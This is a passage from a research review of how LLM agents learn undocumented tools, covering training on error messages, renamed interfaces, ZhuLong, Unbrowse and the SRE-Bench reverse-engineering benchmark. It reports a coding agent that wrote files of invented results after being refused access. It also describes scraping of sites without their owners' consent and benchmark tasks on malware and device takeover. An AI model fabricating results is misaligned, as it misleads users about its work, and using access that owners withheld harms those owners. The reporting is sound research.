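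*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) compared plain documentation, formal schemas, and schemas plus structured error messages in a pilot with one local model. The schemas reduced badly formed calls but not well-formed but pointless ones, and the model completed no tasks under any condition. Sigdel and Baral's larger benchmark, *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), has 6,800 tasks with injected faults. On this benchmark, methods that used the schema recovered better from certain faults, but overall success remained limited.

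Real tools often give less help than the best of these messages. Woo and colleagues cite Mehan's audit of servers that use the Model Context Protocol. The standard fields in the servers' replies flagged 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures but never gave a cause or a remedy. Listing the accepted values would help agents most, although a tool's owner may have security reasons not to.

### Repeat, change or stop

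Only some failed requests need correcting. Woo and colleagues distinguish three cases by what the agent should do next. If a service returns code 503 because it is briefly unavailable, the agent should send the same request again. If an error reports that a required value is empty, the agent should fill it in. If the service returns 403 because the agent lacks permission, the agent should stop and tell the user.

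In one study, six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters often responded wrongly to errors, even though the tool's result included the error. After a temporary failure, five of the six repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. They corrected a fixable call in 2% to 80% of cases, depending on the model.

The researchers then moved the same error text from the tool's result into a note in the user's part of the conversation and deleted the failed call. Those five models almost always repeated or corrected the call when they should. But two models became worse at stopping when they should, unless the note also included a sentence about what to do. That sentence was not enough for Llama models. With the error left in the tool's result, Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of permission errors and other failures it could not fix. When the note and its guidance replaced the failed call, it stopped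 after 2%. When the researchers kept the failed call and put the note after it, the model stopped every time.

An agent's next request therefore depends on both the information in an error and where the error appears in the prompt. The added sentences told the models what kind of step to take, so these results measure how well models follow such guidance rather than how well they diagnose faults themselves. The models tested are also much weaker than the best current ones.

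Woo and colleagues also tested a coding agent using the arrangement that kept the failed call. The agent had to fetch data from a service, which refused access in 12 runs. With the note, the agent made one request and reported the problem every time. Without it, the agent averaged 7.7 requests on Qwen3-8B and wrote a file of invented results in a third of its runs. On the larger Qwen3-32B, it averaged 3.8 requests and invented results in half of its runs. Six tasks per model are too few for the exact percentages to mean much, but the runs show how an agent can keep treating a refusal as a mistake in its request.

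Repeating a call can also do harm. If an agent's booking request times out, the service may already have recorded the booking, in which case a second request would create a duplicate. Woo and colleagues advise checking what the first request did before sending it again, unless the call only reads data or the service discards duplicates.

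## What does training on tool use add?

By having models practise with tools, developers try to build habits that would help with almost any service. One such habit is checking whether a booking went through before sending the request again. But practice also makes a model familiar with the particular tools it practised on, so a higher score afterwards may come from better habits or from that familiarity.

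### Practice with a checker

Training often starts with imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce records of a stronger model's successful runs. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model makes its own attempts:

1. The model tries the same task several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. A checker scores each result. For the inventory task, a short program could compare the agent's count with the true one.
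3. The training program adjusts the model's weights so that the actions in successful attempts become more likely.

A common method called GRPO compares the attempts with one another. In its simplest form, attempt *i* changes the weights in proportion to

(*Rᵢ* − *R̄*) × Σₜ ∇ log π(*aₜ* | *hₜ*)

where *Rᵢ* is the attempt's score, *R̄* is the average score of all the attempts, and π(*aₜ* | *hₜ*) is the probability the model gave to action *aₜ* after everything it had seen so far. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25. Every action in a successful attempt then counts with a factor of 0.75 and every action in a failed one with −0.25. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, the factors are zero and the model learns nothing. *Rufus-Air*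 (2026), a training recipe for an open model, therefore leaves out tasks that the model always or never solves.

Training with this formula reinforces habits and facts alike. Suppose that in both successful attempts the model tried `page`, read the error and switched to `page_number`. Training makes it more likely both to take a name from an error message and to write `page_number`. Remembering the name is enough if the model practises only on this service, but if it practises on 1,000 services with different names, each name helps with one service while reading the error helps with all of them. The variety of the training environments should therefore matter a great deal.

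### Where the tools come from

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes large-scale training on tool use at the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real MCP tools from the code-sharing site GitHub and had language models invent over 20,000 more, in fields from financial trading to robot control. It generated thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools, and gave them tasks with written criteria for success. A simulator stood in for the tools, keeping track of what earlier calls had changed and sometimes returning partial failures that the agents had to handle. A language model judged the runs, and Kimi K2 learned to imitate the successful ones. For programming, where a simulator might be inaccurate, Moonshot also used real software and real tests.

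DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, used real tools for most of the reinforcement learning of its model DeepSeek-V3.2. These tools were used in about 50,000 search tasks, 25,000 programming tasks and 6,000 tasks that involve running code. DeepSeek also had an agent build 1,827 synthetic environments, with 4,417 tasks such as planning a trip under a budget. The agent created the data, tools and checker for each environment and gradually made the tasks harder. DeepSeek discarded tasks that its model could not solve in 100 attempts.

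*K2-Horizon* (2026) explains that live MCP servers limit how often a client may call them and are unstable at scale, so its training runs use a language model to simulate tools. The model reads a tool's documentation, checks that each call has every required argument, no invented ones and the right data types, and then returns realistic output. Such a simulator presumably behaves as the documentation describes. An agent can learn from it to read schemas and repair malformed calls, but will seldom meet a tool whose documentation is wrong, so it gets little practice in doubting documentation.

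The way a training program presents tools also affects what an agent has to learn. *Rufus-Air* uses 10,000 tasks in 1,000 synthetic environments, each with about 35 tools. The environments were designed for an agent to list the available tools before calling one, but *Rufus-Air* puts every tool's schema in the prompt, so the agent doesn't have to list them first.

### What carries over to unfamiliar environments

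DeepSeek tested whether its synthetic tasks teach anything general. It started with a version of the model that had learned by imitation and trained it with reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three outside tests of tool use, whose tools and environments did not appear in this training. Reinforcement learning on only search and programming brought no improvement on those tests. The synthetic tasks may have helped because they are more varied, or because they are more like the tests. For example, looking up hotels and restaurants for a trip is closer than programming to the customer service tasks in one of the tests.

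In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) separated the environments more strictly. They trained two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. In the environment where a model had trained, the smaller model's score rose by 51 points on average and the larger model's by 41. In the other environments, their scores rose by an average of 3.3 and 3.4 points, respectively.

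These averages include some large gains and losses. After training on SearchQA, where an agent answers questions with a search engine, the larger model's score in the simulated shop WebShop rose from 28.6 to 47.1. An untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, while the trained one searched for the key details. After training in BabyAI, a grid world that lists the available actions at every step, the larger model's WebShop score fell to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this to dependence on the list. In Ray and Goyal's text games, lists of allowed commands helped most, but an agent that always has one in training may not learn to manage without it.

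Poor feedback also seems to limit what an agent learns. The household simulator AlfWorld answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens." An agent trained there and then tested on SearchQA repeated nearly the same query until it failed, while one trained on SearchQA made its queries more specific. Overconfidence was also common after training. More than a tenth of the errors in every environment came from agents that stuck to an early belief without checking it.

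*OpenForgeRL* (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed the harness, the software that surrounds a model and presents its tools. Training with a harness called ZeroClaw raised a model's success rate with that harness from 32.5% to 46.0%. The model also improved with two harnesses it hadn't trained with, from 11.4% to 14.7% with OpenClaw and from 12.2% to 16.8% with Codex. Relative to the starting scores, the gains were 42% with ZeroClaw, 29% with OpenClaw and 38% with Codex, so more of the improvement may have carried over to the new harnesses than the percentage-point gains suggest.

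The best evidence for a habit of gathering information before acting comes from environments that deliberately withhold information. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, generated 3,300 such environments. For each one, a program samples and solves a mathematical problem, such as how much stock to order when several products share a warehouse. A language model then turns the problem into a set of tools. In the warehouse example, the agent can see prices, current stock and a forecast, but not the table of actual demand. Some calls only reveal information, and making them leaves fewer turns for decisions.

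The score compares the agent's result *u* with that of a simple default strategy, *u₀*, and the best possible result, *u\**:

*r* = (*u* − *u₀*) / (*u\** − *u₀*)

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. If the default strategy earns 200, the best possible one earns 1,000 and the agent earns 800, the score is 600 / 800 = 0.75. Training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on three families of problems raised its average score over five families from 0.20 to 0.82. It also improved on all eight families that it had not trained on, some of which called for different kinds of decisions or observations.

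The same model solved such problems well when the prompt stated everything, so Shen and colleagues conclude that most of what it could learn was how to act in a changing system. That includes both keeping track of stock and commitments and probing for hidden facts, which the scores do not measure separately. Outside the generated environments, the trained model ended a simulated year of running an online shop with 3.4 times the original model's balance, but it gained only 2.8 points on the interactive parts of a standard function-calling test.

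### Learning the interface instead of the task

Training can also make a model better at a task but worse at the same task when the actions have different names. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models trained to imitate recorded runs. They replaced the action names with synonyms or meaningless labels, but the descriptions still explained what each action did.

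In AlfWorld, training by imitation raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 50.5% to 55% with the original names, but lowered it from 49% to 44% with synonyms and from 45% to 36% with meaningless labels. In WebShop, AgentLM-14B's score fell from 61.2 with the original names to 4.4 with synonyms, but in a database environment the same model scored about 38 with all three sets of names.

Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, tried to train away this dependence on familiar names. They argue that a checker rewards a model equally whether it reads the descriptions or recognises a familiar name, so ordinary training doesn't favour reading. Varying the names in training helps, but each version is still rewarded separately. Their method, Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR), adds a penalty when the model chooses differently under equivalent interfaces.

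It presents each training task in two forms. In the neutral form, `forecast(city, date)` becomes `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`, with its description unchanged. The altered form also includes a second version of every tool that is worse in some stated way, such as being slower or out of date, and gives all the tools new labels and a new order. The training program tracks which tools correspond, so it can compare the model's choices across the two forms even though the correct calls look different.

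The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σₐ *p*(*a*) log [*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)]

Here *q*(*a*) is the probability of choosing tool *a* under the neutral form and *p*(*a*) the probability under the altered one. Answering without a tool also counts as a choice. If the model calls the forecast tool with probability 0.9 under the neutral form but only 0.6 under the altered one, and otherwise calls nothing, the divergence is 0.6 log(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4 / 0.1), or about 0.31. If the probabilities match, it is zero. The full objective is

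loss = task loss + λ₁ × *D*(same response) + λ₂ × *D*(new responses)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. For the λ₁ term, the program takes one response, relabels the tools throughout and compares the model's choices at each decision, so the reasoning stays the same. For the λ₂ term, the model writes fresh responses to both forms, since additional tools may call for different reasoning, and the program compares the average choices. Probability that moves to an inferior twin raises the penalty.

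Tajdini and colleagues tested this on 2,501 function-calling tasks with changes they had not used in training. Some tests added typing errors or distracting tools. Others offered two equivalent tools, one with a familiar name and one that was cheaper or faster. The cheaper or faster tool was the correct choice, whether the request asked for a cheaper or faster tool or stated no preference. The table gives the percentage of correct calls.

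| Model and training | Unchanged | Typos and distractors | Better tool requested | No preference stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no added training | 63.7 | 59.9 | 24.2 | 17.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 73.3 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 20.9 |
| Several interfaces | 74.0 | 71.5 | 51.5 | 39.6 |
| Several interfaces and CIPR | 74.9 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no added training | 84.2 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 55.3 |
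| Standard reinforcement learning | 84.8 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 60.2 |
| Several interfaces | 84.8 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 70.7 |
| Several interfaces and CIPR | 85.0 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 73.0 |

Most of the improvement came from neutral names rather than the new consistency penalty. When the request asked for the better tool, the smaller model scored 29.3% with standard training and 53.6% with CIPR. But the models trained on several interfaces also used neutral names in the test, through a program that translated their calls. Giving neutral names to the model with standard training alone raised its score to 46.0%, because the familiar name could no longer mislead it. Training on several interfaces added 5.5 points, and the consistency penalty added the last 2.1. Because each version was trained only once, the 2.1-point gain could partly reflect luck in training.

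The inferior twins contributed more than the penalty. Without them, the score fell to 48.1%. When training used a single similar tool in place of both the twins and the reordering, the model learned a different shortcut based on position. It was right 70.8% of the time when the correct tool came before its costlier equivalent and 16.5% when the correct tool came after.

Results on RoTBench, the benchmark with damaged tool names, are less favourable. Tajdini and colleagues ran it with the original names and again with neutral labels. Replacing the damaged names with labels would have removed the damage, so they replaced the clean names and then damaged the labels in the same ways. The results for Qwen3.5-4B are percentages of calls with the right tool and arguments.

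| Training | Original names, clean | Original names, damaged | Neutral labels, clean | Neutral labels, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 53.3 | 36.3 | 42.9 | 35.5 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 42.9 | 28.4 | 37.1 | 31.3 |
| Several interfaces | 53.3 | 45.6 | 52.4 | 49.0 |
| Several interfaces and CIPR | 52.4 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 39.7 |

On the damaged neutral labels, the model scored over nine points higher without the consistency penalty than with it. On Qwen2.5-3B, the versions with and without the penalty tied at 36.3%. Standard reinforcement learning slightly improved Qwen3.5-4B's function-calling score but lowered its RoTBench score. The evidence for training on varied interfaces is therefore stronger than the evidence for the consistency penalty.

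CIPR also had no advantage in the longer conversations of τ²-bench, a later version of the simulated customer service test, where standard training gave Qwen3.5-4B a higher score with both the unchanged and the altered tools. In the single-call tests, CIPR mainly reduced calls to the more expensive or slower tool and hardly changed the rate of wrong arguments.

CIPR also improved AgentLM-7B, a smaller relative of the WebShop model above. Before this training, renaming its actions from "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" cut its score from 78.9 to 5.5. Afterward, it scored 76.0 with those synonyms, but still scored zero when the two actions' names were swapped. Such training encourages an agent to read descriptions, which it needs to do when names are misleading but cannot do on a service that has no descriptions.

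### Adapting after training

Some methods adapt an agent to new software after its training has finished. *Grounded Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail on a new travel website. In a syntactic mismatch, the agent misreads the environment's format, such as by looking for a button called "Search" when the button is labelled "Go". In a semantic mismatch, the agent misunderstands how the environment behaves, such as by pressing "Go" and expecting a list of flights when the site opens a calendar.

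For syntactic mismatches, they add a small vector δ to the model's internal representation *H* just before the model scores the possible next tokens:

scores = (*H* + δ)*W*ᵀ

where *W* is the fixed matrix that turns the representation into scores. The vector starts at zero. Before each action, the program changes δ slightly so that the model would better predict the text already in its prompt. Since that text contains "Go", the model becomes more likely to write "Go" in its next action. The program resets δ for each new task, or for each new user request in one of the tests, and never changes the model's own weights.

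This adds only about 3% to the response time, but the gains are also small. Qwen2.5-14B's score rose from 17% to 18% on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, from 18.5% to 20% on function calling, and from 21.6% to 25.2% on τ-Bench's airline tasks.

To address semantic mismatches, Chen and colleagues let an agent explore an environment before it receives a task. A language model invents ten users or goals for each environment, such as a newcomer who searches for a flight without choosing a date. The agent acts them out, and a model turns each observed change into a rule, for example that pressing "Go" opens a calendar. Another model removes trivial and repeated rules, and the rest go into the prompt for later tasks. Hallinan and colleagues' ToolObserver also learns from use, but from attempts at actual tasks.

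Exploration raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 30% to 35% on WebArena and from 55.5% to 64% on function calling. The most striking gain was on tasks that span several websites, from 2% to 23%, but there are only 48 of these, so the number solved rose from about one to 11. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini solved 12% of them without exploring and did no better after exploring, which suggests that GPT-4.1's starting score was unusually low. GPT-4.1 also lost three or four points on each of three sites, perhaps because the rules added little that it could not have guessed and made the prompt longer.

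GPT-4o-mini did not need a stronger model to explore for it, since it reached 19% on WebArena with rules from its own exploration and 18% with rules from GPT-4.1's. It could evidently discover useful rules, but it did not discover enough of them while working on tasks. Exploration used about 7 million tokens per website, which is worthwhile only if the agent returns often. Combining exploration with the small vector scored one point higher than exploration alone on WebArena and one point lower on function calling.

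### Separating skill from coverage

Training on tool use may give an agent wider coverage, which would make it better at software that resembles its training environments. It may also teach a general skill of finding out what the agent needs to know, which would help with unfamiliar software too. Testing the agent on tools not used in training is weak evidence of this skill if they come from the same generator as the training tools, since they may share its conventions. Renamed tools are also a weak test because their structure is still familiar.

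A better test would use software with an invented structure and at least one rule that an agent can discover only from the software's replies. Copies of a model from before and after training would each do the tasks twice, once with informative replies and once with bare ones such as "bad request". The test would measure how much more the trained copy benefits from the informative replies. For example, the untrained copy might succeed on 20% of tasks with bare replies and 30% with informative ones. If training raises these figures to 40% and 50%, informative replies still add 10 points, so the agent has become better at guessing but no better at using replies. A rise to 22% and 55% would show that it has learned to use what the software returns, because informative replies now add 33 points.

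The test should also vary the number of training environments while keeping the total number of tasks the same, to show whether variety produces the skill. Shen and colleagues' hidden-information environments come closest to this design, and their results suggest that training likely produces some general skill. In other studies, the gains in unfamiliar environments are mostly much smaller than those in familiar ones, so much of what training adds is probably coverage of particular environments.

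## How does this help agents use real software that lacks documentation?

An agent has to relearn an unfamiliar program for each task unless its findings are saved. This hardly matters for a service with one oddly named parameter, but it matters much more for specialist software with many poorly described functions, which a model's training has probably covered thinly. Some recent systems therefore let an agent explore the software first and keep its findings for later tasks.

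### Filling gaps in a chip-design manual

Chip designers draw circuits in large commercial programs and write short scripts to automate repetitive steps. *ZhuLong* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes such scripts for two of these programs, Empyrean Aether and Cadence Virtuoso. The researchers work for the chipmaker Changxin Memory Technologies, not for either program's vendor. The scripts call the program's functions, but the manuals often leave out which values a function accepts, what it returns and when it fails.

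The agent can search for functions, read their documentation and run code in an isolated environment, correcting its script from the errors it receives. Before it gets any tasks, an exploration stage improves the documentation:

1. The agent reads what the manual contains about a function and looks for gaps, such as a number with no stated range.
2. It turns each gap into a question that a test can settle. Does the function accept an empty list? Does it allow negative values?
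3. It writes a small script for each question, runs it and notes whether the call succeeds, fails or returns something unexpected.
4. It revises its account of the function and decides whether to test further.
5. It adds the findings to the function's documentation, where the agent will see them in later tasks.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 158 scripting tasks for Aether, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A task counted as solved if the script ran without errors and passed every check on its results.

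| What the model could use | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Only its own knowledge | 23.6 |
| Search of the documentation | 32.3 |
| Search, with the explored documentation | 37.3 |
| Running code, with exploration but no search | 34.2 |
| Search and running code | 75.3 |
| Search, running code and exploration | 78.5 |

Combining search with running code helped a great deal, though either one alone did little. An error message can help an agent fix a call to the right function, but it seldom shows that a different function exists, so the agent also needs a way to find one. Restarting a task helped too. The full system could do this up to twice, and when limited to one try it solved 62.7% of tasks.

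Exploration added 3.2 percentage points to the full system, or five tasks out of 158, which is few enough to be chance. It added 5 points when the agent could not run code. The larger gain makes sense because an agent that can run code can discover some of the same facts during the task.

Exploration had a clearer effect on how much work the agent did. The agent read documentation 9% more often and ran code 27% less often. Liu and colleagues report a 22.1% reduction in tool calls per run, but the agent made more runs with the explored documentation than without it, so the reduction per task was smaller. The average fell from 43 calls per task to 37, or about 14%.

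The test was easier than daily work in one respect: nearly 89% of the tasks came from API references and examples in the documentation, so most concerned functions with at least some description. On 20 further tasks involving designs open on the screen, the agent solved 60% in Aether and 50% in Virtuoso, with only one try at each task and no explored documentation.

Some failures also show what exploration missed. In one task, the agent had to delete shapes from a design. It passed an ordinary Python list to the function that selects shapes, which accepted the list without an error but did not select the shapes properly. The delete function then failed with a message that gave no reason. The agent ran its code five more times, changing only its test code, not the list. Hidden rules like this caused 12 of the 21 failures that Liu and colleagues examined by hand. The exploration stage works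 through one function at a time, which may be why it missed a rule that matters only when two functions are used together.

### The interfaces behind web pages

Many websites have no public API, but their pages still need data. A shop's page may fetch its prices from an endpoint that the shop's developers wrote for their own use and never documented. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) presents Unbrowse, a system that lets agents call these endpoints directly. Tham works for Unbrowse AI, the company behind the system, and Unbrowse charges fees to search its index and install entries from it, so the results come from people with an interest in them.

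Unbrowse learns how a site's endpoints work by observing the requests that its pages make while an agent uses the site through a browser. It discards requests for advertising, visitor statistics and images. For each remaining endpoint, it records the parameters, the structure of the reply and the kind of login required. It stores this record in a shared index, while passwords and other credentials stay on the user's machine. Another agent that needs the same data can then call the endpoint without opening a browser. If the index has no suitable entry, or the entry no longer works, the system goes back to the browser and learns the interface there.

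Tham and colleagues timed simple lookups on 94 sites, such as the number of stars a project has on GitHub. A direct call took 950 milliseconds on average, compared with 3,404 for a browser. Direct calls were faster on every site, with a median speedup of 5.4 times.

The conditions favoured Unbrowse. All 94 sites were already in the index, and the researchers timed the third call, after two warm-up calls. They also excluded tasks where the browser did not produce the same answer. The median advantage was 2.1 times on sites with strong protection against automated visitors, compared with 6.8 times on unprotected sites.

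In another respect, the comparison put Unbrowse at a disadvantage, because the browser followed a fixed script that already contained the location of each piece of data on the page. An agent would have to find the data first, which takes longer. The test therefore measured the time browsers spend loading pages, not whether agents complete more tasks with internal APIs. Tham and colleagues cite better evidence on that point from Song and colleagues, whose agents did over 24% better on WebArena when they could use APIs as well as a browser, although those APIs were documented.

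Tham and colleagues also estimate that finding the data through a browser costs an agent $0.10 to $0.53 per task, mostly for the model's reasoning. Installing an entry from the index costs half a cent to two cents, and calling the endpoint again is free unless the site's owner charges for it. They assume that the browsing agent starts from scratch each time. An agent that kept private notes on the sites it visits often could avoid much of the browsing cost without paying for an index.

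Site owners can register to receive payment, but Unbrowse also covers sites whose owners have not agreed to take part. Tham and colleagues describe these cases as a legal grey area. The system does not bypass logins, but it does not yet check robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a site automated visitors should avoid.

### Programs without source code

Much commercial software reaches its users only as a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. Compiling removes comments and often function names. To find out what a binary does or what file format it uses, an analyst has to reverse engineer it, working back from the instructions to their purpose.

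Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, built SRE-Bench to measure how well agents do this. Specialists spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 programs that have never been public, with an average of about 16,900 lines of code. The secrecy is essential, because if an agent recognises a program, its score reflects memory instead of analysis, as DAPLab's *SRE-Bench*, the project's page at Columbia University, points out. Compiling the programs in different ways, about half the time with added protection against analysis, produced 262 binaries. Each comes with six tasks, which depend on the kind of program:

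- **Network protocol:** the agent receives a client program and five partial recordings of its traffic, and has to write its own client for the server.
- **File format:** the agent receives a compression program but no decompressor, and has to recover the exact contents of six archives.
- **Game:** the agent has to trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play.
- **Malware:** the agent has to write a tool that cleans up after a harmless imitation of malware without damaging other data.
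- **Firmware:** the agent has to take control of a simulated device, in six stages.

Each challenge is one binary, and an attempt counts only if all six tasks succeed. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 88.0% of the challenges in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Spence and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, break these results down further. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that fully solved each kind of program, combining their figures for different programming languages.

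| Kind of program | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | 94.1 | 94.5 |
| File format | 93.8 | 99.6 |
| Game | 12.5 | 68.4 |
| Malware | 20.3 | 88.3 |
| Firmware (six binaries) | 83.3 | 100 |

The protocol and format tasks come closest to inferring an undocumented interface, and the older model already solved nearly all of them. Most of the newer model's gain came from the game and malware tasks. In the games, the agent has to find behaviours that give no sign of having happened, some of which depend on several parts of the program at once.

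These results come from models run without a spending limit and without the safeguards that make public versions refuse some security work. Under the conditions ordinary customers have, the public version of GPT-6 Astra refused so often that only 181 of the 262 runs could be graded. It fully solved 149, or 82.3% of the graded runs but 57% of all the binaries. With a limit of 500 steps and six hours, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of its graded runs.

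That last figure was the best result in August 2026, when the first version of *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* called reverse engineering "largely unsolved". GPT-6 Astra appeared within weeks. Part of the apparent jump from 31.5% to 88.0% comes from the change in conditions, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached 55.9% without the limits. The remaining 32 points or so are a real difference between the models.

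The score for four attempts needs more careful interpretation than the score for one, because it counts a binary as solved if any of the four was right, and the researchers used a private grader to identify the right ones. For 69 of the 262 binaries, GPT-6 Astra produced both right and wrong solutions. A user with an unknown program has no such grader and would have to work out which solution to trust.

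All the agents in the public comparison had the same professional software. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), an evaluation company's page on the benchmark, reports that nearly all of them used it in much the same way, whatever their score, so better tools do not explain the differences between models. Spending more did not help either. The most expensive runs were mostly on protected programs that the agent never analysed successfully.

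A separate experiment shows how much easier a familiar program is for agents. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both tried eight versions of each of three unprotected compression programs. Both fully solved every version of a new program of only about 1,100 lines, and every version of a publicly available compressor in which the researchers had changed about 200 lines. The public compressor cost less than $3 a version. On the large private program, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven versions and GPT-5.5 solved three, at $24 to $31 a version. An agent's success on well-known software can therefore be a poor guide to how it will do on a company's own software.

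Names mattered less to the stronger models, as in the experiments with renamed tools. When the researchers removed function names from the binaries, the scores of the four weakest models fell by 50% to 71%, while GPT-6 Astra's did not fall. Protecting the binaries against analysis cut the average score of the public GPT-5.6 Sol from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10, although each point cost about one and a half times as much. Releasing only a protected binary therefore gives an owner less secrecy than it used to.

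### Connecting services without their owners' help

Changxin's engineers extended the documentation of other companies' software, and Unbrowse indexes sites whether or not their owners take part. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that agents will make this kind of connection normal. Their term is universal interoperability, meaning that any two digital services can exchange data through an agent. The argument has four steps:

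1. Connecting two services has always required programmers to write and maintain code, so many useful connections were not worth the money.
2. Large platforms also have a reason to stay closed, because users who cannot take their data and contacts elsewhere tend to remain.
3. An agent can work out which fields in two formats correspond and write the code that translates between them, which removes most of the expense.
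4. If a platform offers no API, an agent can use its web pages as a person would, so withholding an API no longer keeps other services out.

Marro and Torr conclude that interoperability becomes much cheaper and "effectively unavoidable". Users could then switch services without losing their data, and a charity or local council could connect its old systems without a large technical staff.

The third step has good support. ZhuLong tripled the number of working scripts for a commercial program, and the best models recover private formats from binaries with few mistakes. The fourth is less certain. Marro and Torr support it with results on WebArena, where the best agents completed 8.87% of tasks in March 2023 and 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. Progress has been fast, but a business connection may have to work thousands of times. At 71.6% per task, an agent would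 complete ten independent tasks in a row only about 4% of the time.

WebArena's sites are also copies with no defenses against agents, while owners of real sites may try to keep them out. Marro and Torr mention that Cloudflare, which protects many websites, sends suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of useless text. Many sites also prohibit automated access in their terms of service. "Unavoidable" is therefore too strong, since owners can still make a connection slow, unreliable or legally risky.

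Marro and Torr also warn that, even with a formal specification, an agent may have to guess business rules that the owner assumes every developer knows. They say that finding these rules by trial and error makes the connection less reliable and slower to build. They recommend that owners add short explanations to each endpoint, link to existing guides or provide a service that answers agents' questions. All of these need the owner's cooperation. Agents can evidently connect services without it, but these recommendations imply that they would do so better with it.

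Marro and Torr also respond to several objections. They accept that platforms charge for API access to cover their costs and that agents may add traffic while reducing advertising income, and they want agents to pay the same fees and follow the same limits as human developers. Another objection is that only laws can open closed platforms, as the European Union's Digital Markets Act does for large messaging services. They reply that legislation is slow and agents can help in the meantime. They acknowledge that users may become dependent on the company that supplies their agent instead of on the platform.

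### When exploration pays for itself

If exploring the software takes *E* more effort than doing the first task the ordinary way, and each later task takes *s* less effort as a result, exploration will have saved as much effort as it added after *E* / *s* later tasks.

The best figures for this come from Tham and colleagues, who had Unbrowse learn 20 sites that were new to it. Learning a site took 12.4 seconds on average, about 9 seconds longer than getting the data with the browser script. Each later call saves about 2.5 seconds, so the fourth one makes up the difference, in line with the break-even point of three to five uses that the researchers report. On two of the 20 sites, Unbrowse found no usable endpoint and had to read the page instead.

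The calculation for ZhuLong is less complete, because Liu and colleagues do not report how many tool calls exploration took. Exploration saved about six calls per task, or 946 over the 158 tasks in the test. If exploring all the functions took more calls than that, it did not reduce the total for the test. But a chipmaker's engineers would presumably write many more than 158 scripts over the life of the program, and exploration can run when nobody is waiting for an answer.

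The two systems also differ in what they explore. ZhuLong works through functions in advance, which spares the first user a delay but may waste effort on functions that nobody ever calls. Unbrowse learns an interface only when an agent needs it. Because agents share what is learned, a site that each agent visits only once can still be worth learning if many agents visit it.

### When the software changes

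Stored findings are a kind of documentation and go out of date in the same way. If an interface changes before enough agents have used the stored version, exploration takes more time than it saves. The table applies Unbrowse's average times to interfaces that last for different numbers of uses before changing, counting the first discovery as one use. The browser script took 3.4 seconds each time.

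| Uses before the interface changes | Average seconds per use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.1 |

These averages leave out the time that agents waste on calls that no longer work. To reduce that waste, Unbrowse repeats safe, read-only requests every six hours and compares the replies with the stored description. It marks an endpoint for another check if a field has disappeared or changed type. This comparison would miss a change in what a field means. If a shop's `amount` field switched from cents to dollars, it would still contain a number, so the agent would calculate wrong totals without getting an error message.

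Unbrowse also ranks recently updated entries higher, using

freshness = 1 / (1 + *d* / 30)

where *d* is the number of days since the last update. An entry falls to half its original freshness after 30 days. But freshness makes up only 15% of the ranking, so this lowers the total by just 7.5 points out of 100, and an old entry with a good record can still come first. Tham and colleagues had not yet finished the part of the system that automatically withdraws an entry after repeated failures.

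ZhuLong explores each function once, and Liu and colleagues don't describe a way to update the findings when a vendor releases a new version. The agent can still run code, so it may learn from an error that a note is outdated. A simple safeguard would be to keep the small test scripts from the exploration stage and rerun them after each upgrade. The agent would then need to explore again only where a result had changed.

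Marro and Torr propose that services publish their changes in a form that programs can read, and that every connection an agent builds carry a version number. Without such notice, users must choose between speed and flexibility. Code that an agent writes once takes little computation to run but only handles the old format, while an agent that reads every reply can adapt to a new format but uses more computation each time. Unbrowse combines the two approaches by calling the stored endpoint first and returning to the browser if the call fails.

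## When does the skill fail?

An agent can fail on software that works properly and has not changed. Sometimes the system resembles nothing the model knows, so the agent has to learn every rule from the replies. At other times the system looks familiar but works differently, and the agent's prior expectations lead it to misread the replies. This second kind of failure is harder to notice because the agent can finish the task and report a wrong result, whereas an agent that is lost tends to get errors or make no progress.

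### Invented worlds

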